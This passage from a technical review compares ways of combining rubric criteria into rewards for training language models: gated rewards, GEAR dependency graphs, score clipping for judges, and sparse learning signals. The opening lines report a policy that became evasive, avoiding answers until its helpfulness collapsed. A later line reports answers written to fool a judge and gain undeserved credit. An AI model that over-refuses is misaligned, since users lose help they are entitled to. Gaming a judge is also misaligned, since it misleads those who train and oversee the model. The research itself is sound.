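With flattening only, the policy avoided answering so often that its helpfulness collapsed. The formula does not predict this, because without the extra penalty, a gain in harmlessness never raises the reward more than it would in the plain sum, and above the threshold it raises it less. The policy should therefore have had less reason to be evasive. The result may reflect unstable training more than the shape of the reward. The comparison also used a sum with equal weights, so a sum that gave harmlessness more weight might have achieved some of the same improvement.

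### Setting the reward to zero

A gate cancels the reward when an answer fails something essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train models that answer questions about images. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores *s* multiplied by two masks:

$$R = m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}} \sum_k w_k s_k$$

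The content mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two essential criteria score 0.5 or more but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format mask is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

Suppose a question asks how much sales rose between two years on a chart. The essential criterion, giving the right figure, has a weight of 0.7, and an additional criterion, quoting the sales for both years, has a weight of 0.3. An answer that quotes the sales for both years but subtracts wrongly scores 0.3 under a plain sum and 0 under the gate. With the gate, quoting the sales therefore adds 0.3 when the figure is right and 0 when it is wrong, so *D* is 0.3. Once an answer has passed the gate, the additional criteria add up, which is the conditional independence that Bacchus and Grove describe.

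Many answers score close together on automatic checks, so Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of answers before applying the mask. This can make the gate stricter than it looks. If every answer in a group is above a set threshold on a criterion, the worst gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. Suppose a group's scores run from 0.90 to 0.99 on each of two essential criteria, all above the threshold. An answer that scores 0.97 on both is rescaled to about 0.89 on both. By the rule above, it has only partly met two essential criteria, so it earns nothing.

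They compared their method with training on a check of the final answer alone. Starting from a model that averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks, they repeated the comparison on three sets of training data:

| Training data | Final answer only | Gated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The comparison does not show that the gate caused the gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points. The gated method also introduced the rubrics, a specially trained judge and the stretched scores, and the comparison did not include a version that used the same rubrics with a plain sum.

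### Modelling how criteria depend on each other

Lv and colleagues use the term "false credit propagation" for a sum that counts a criterion whose precondition has failed. The total can then be wrong even if the judge is right about every criterion. Their remedy, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), links parent criteria to child criteria in a graph. Each link has a retention factor *λ*, the share of the child's credit that remains when the parent fails.

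| Link | Retention factor | Example of parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain; adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium reading is normal; concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0.0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant; wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

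The judge gives each criterion *i* a probability *pᵢ* of being met. Working down from the criteria that have no parents, GEAR adjusts each probability for the state of its parents:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with the adjusted probabilities in place of the original ones.

In the potassium example, suppose the explanation and the conclusion each have a weight of 0.5. An answer concludes that low potassium is unlikely without explaining the reading, and the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.1 and the conclusion 0.9. A plain sum gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. GEAR lowers the conclusion's probability to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252, which reduces the reward to about 0.18. If the judge had also given the explanation 0.9, GEAR would have lowered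 the conclusion's probability only to 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.828, for a reward of about 0.86, compared with 0.9 from a plain sum.

With definite verdicts, the retention factor directly sets the size of the interaction:

| Rule | Both met | Parent only | Child only | Neither | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak prerequisite | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
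| Strong prerequisite | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hard gate on the child | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In general, *D* is the child's weight multiplied by 1 − *λ*.

The pregnancy example that Lv and colleagues give to the model that builds the graphs shows how a link can give a worse answer a higher score. The parent criterion checks whether the answer mentions the pregnancy, and the child penalizes recommending the unsafe drug. If an answer recommends the drug but never mentions the pregnancy, the parent fails and the penalty disappears. Suppose mentioning the pregnancy earns 1 point and recommending the drug loses 5. An answer that does both scores −4, while one that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy scores 0. The penalty should instead depend on whether the prompt describes a pregnant patient.

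### How well GEAR works

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical, writing and legal tasks. The main runs differed only in the aggregation rule, and every rule combined the same kind of verdicts, one for each criterion. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 |
| Hard gating on the same graph | 64.0 |
| GEAR | 72.6 |
| GEAR's method with randomly rewired links | 65.6 |
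| GEAR's method with one retention factor for all links | 70.0 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then summed | 69.9 |

The standard deviation over three training runs was about 0.5 for each of the first three rows. On Llama 3.1 8B, the flat sum averaged 66.6, hard gating 64.1, and GEAR 73.9.

This is closer to a direct test of additivity than the medical experiment with grouped criteria, because the judge did not read several criteria as one. The control with random links suppressed credit through the same number and types of links but did slightly worse than the sum, so the benefit depends on linking the right criteria.

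It is less clear that GEAR won because its reward was closer to what people value. HealthBench's official score is a sum of points, and policies trained with GEAR averaged 61.5 on it, against 55.2 for those trained on a sum. With a perfect judge and optimiser, the policies trained on the sum should have scored higher, so GEAR may have helped by improving the training signal. The training judge, Qwen3-8B, is a small model, and if it finds that an answer fails a prerequisite, that is a reason to doubt its favourable verdict on a criterion that depends on that prerequisite. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people also preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases that were not ties, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, and they were not experts checking the facts.

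More than half of the gain over the flat sum came from rewriting the criteria, for example by stating that the conclusion about potassium counts only if the answer explains the reading. The reward was still a sum over criteria, but each criterion now included the interaction. A designer who cannot change the aggregation rule can still rewrite the criteria in this way.

Hard gating failed because it removed credit that answers deserved. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept only 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, compared with 65% for GEAR. Part of the problem may be that it rounds the judge's probabilities to yes or no. Lv and colleagues also strengthened GEAR's suppression by raising every retention factor to the fourth power, which turns 0.6 into 0.13 and 0.2 into 0.002. This version is nearly a hard gate, but it used the unrounded probabilities and averaged 68.0,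 better than the sum.

### Correcting the judge's scales

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's reward gain as the rise in a judge's score when an answer really meets that criterion. A criterion with a large gain can dominate a ranking even when all criteria have equal weights. Suppose the gain is 20 points for one criterion and 5 for each of three others. An answer that meets only the first gains 20 points, while an answer that meets only the other three gains 15, so the worse answer ranks higher.

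The obvious correction is to divide each score by its gain. When the researchers did so for a Mistral-7B judge, using the true labels to calculate the gains, the share of groups that the reward put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. To see why, they split the difference in reward between answers *i* and *j* into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \text{noise}$$

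*K* is the number of criteria, *S* is how many of them an answer meets, *Y* is 1 for each criterion the answer meets, *Δₖ* is the gain for criterion *k*, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The first part always favours the answer that meets more criteria, while the second part can help or hurt. The judge's raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second part helped and 86.4% when it hurt.

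Dividing by the gains removes the second part but leaves more noise on criteria with small gains. If scores vary at random by about 4 points, the noise after division is 0.2 on the criterion with a gain of 20 and 0.8 on those with a gain of 5. A criterion that the judge can barely assess then counts as much as one it assesses well, even though its score is much noisier.

The paper's own method, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores instead. It splits the scores for a group of answers into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and clips any score outside that range to the nearer median. In the example, if the medians are 6 points apart, the answer that meets only the first criterion can gain at most 6 points, and the better answer keeps its 15. Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing the judge with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B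 helped more, raising the share to 84.9% without any clipping.

The effect on training was larger. A Mistral-7B policy scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones.

Clipping transforms each score separately, so within a group of answers it adds curvature but no interactions between criteria. The paper also defines the correct order of answers by how many criteria each one meets, which assumes additivity. Its results therefore concern measuring the criteria accurately, which a designer who wants interactions would still need to do.

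### A weaker learning signal

Strict reward rules leave GRPO with more groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a pass-or-fail reward under which only 21 of 6,000 answers scored above zero. Answers that met around 90% of the rubric by weight got zero. With a hybrid reward that gave partial credit, 62% of answers scored above zero.

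The signal can also fade as a policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on right-or-wrong rewards, and the share of answers that contributed nothing to learning rose from about 40% to 69% during training. A group of answers provides no learning signal when all of them are right or all are wrong. Yu and colleagues' gate avoids this problem when every answer passes, because the weighted sum still gives those answers different scores.

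Partial credit helps only if it rewards the right things. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained models to rewrite search queries. A hit-or-miss reward gave answers different scores in only 6.5% of groups. A finer reward based on retrieval alone kept the policy learning, but in the main setting the rewritten queries' top-three results were no better than those from the original queries. Adding expert criteria to the reward improved them.

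### Mistakes by the judge

In the potassium example, suppose an answer meets both criteria but the judge wrongly assigns a probability of 0 to the explanation being present. The plain sum drops from 1 to 0.5, GEAR's reward to 0.1, and a hard gate's to 0. This mistake therefore lowers the reward almost twice as much under GEAR as under the sum. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 instead, GEAR's reward is 0.64 and the sum's is 0.8.

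Errors are more common when a reward depends on several verdicts all being right. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right about 95.0% of individual criteria, but it was right about every criterion in only 87.3% of answers, even with only about three criteria per rubric. Answers written to fool this judge received undeserved credit 18% of the time. When the criterion is essential, that error also allows the answer to receive credit for the other criteria.

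Not all curved sums amplify errors in the raw scores. The slope of the log-sigmoid is never more than 1, so an error in a raw score never changes the reward by more than it would in a plain sum. The Inada-inspired transformation, however, doubles the effect of errors in scores below its threshold when *b* is 2.

### The work of specifying interactions

A rubric with 11 criteria has 110 possible links from one criterion to another. Lv and colleagues sort the criteria into roles, such as core requirements and optional extras, and rule out implausible links. This leaves about 21 candidates per medical rubric, and a language model keeps about 11 of them. The remaining links form a graph, which is built once per rubric and takes about 4 milliseconds to apply to each answer.

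Checking the graphs takes the most work. Two people reviewed 180 of the links and found that 91.7% were valid and that 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type. If the same rates held for the medical rubrics, each would contain about two links that were wrong or mislabelled. The reviewers did not look for missing links, which leave false credit in place.

Other designs still require some decisions, though fewer. A gate needs a label for each criterion, and the log-sigmoid method needs a reference for each property. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt to estimate how good the reference should be.

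### When attributes are substitutes

All the gates and links above treat criteria as complements, which makes the reward less accurate when the criteria are substitutes, as gasoline and ground beef were for von Winterfeldt's subjects. Suppose a rubric for chest pain has one criterion for telling the user to call an ambulance and another for telling them to have someone take them to hospital at once. If either piece of advice is enough, an answer with one or both is worth 1 and an answer with neither is worth 0, so *D* is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. A sum with equal weights has a *D* of 0 and gives half credit for either piece alone. All-or-nothing grouping has a *D* of 1 and gives no credit for either piece alone, so it is further from the true values than the sum it replaces.

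The right formula for this case is

$$R = 1 - (1 - s_1)(1 - s_2)$$

which is the multiplicative utility function from decision analysis with its interaction constant *k* at −1. GEAR cannot represent it, because a failed parent can only reduce a child's credit. Lv and colleagues list such alternatives among the relations that their method does not cover. A designer could also merge the two criteria into one that accepts either piece of advice.

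Curvature can do similar harm without any interaction. Suppose one short story has a 95% chance of being judged good for its plot and a 35% chance for its style, and another has a 60% chance on both. A reader who thinks a memorable plot makes up for clumsy sentences may prefer the first, and adding the chances also puts it ahead, at 1.3 to 1.2. The log-sigmoid reward ranks the second higher because it depends on the product of the chances, which is 0.36 for the second story and about 0.33 for the first. That ranking suits someone who wants every property to be good, but not a reader who will accept weak style for a strong plot.
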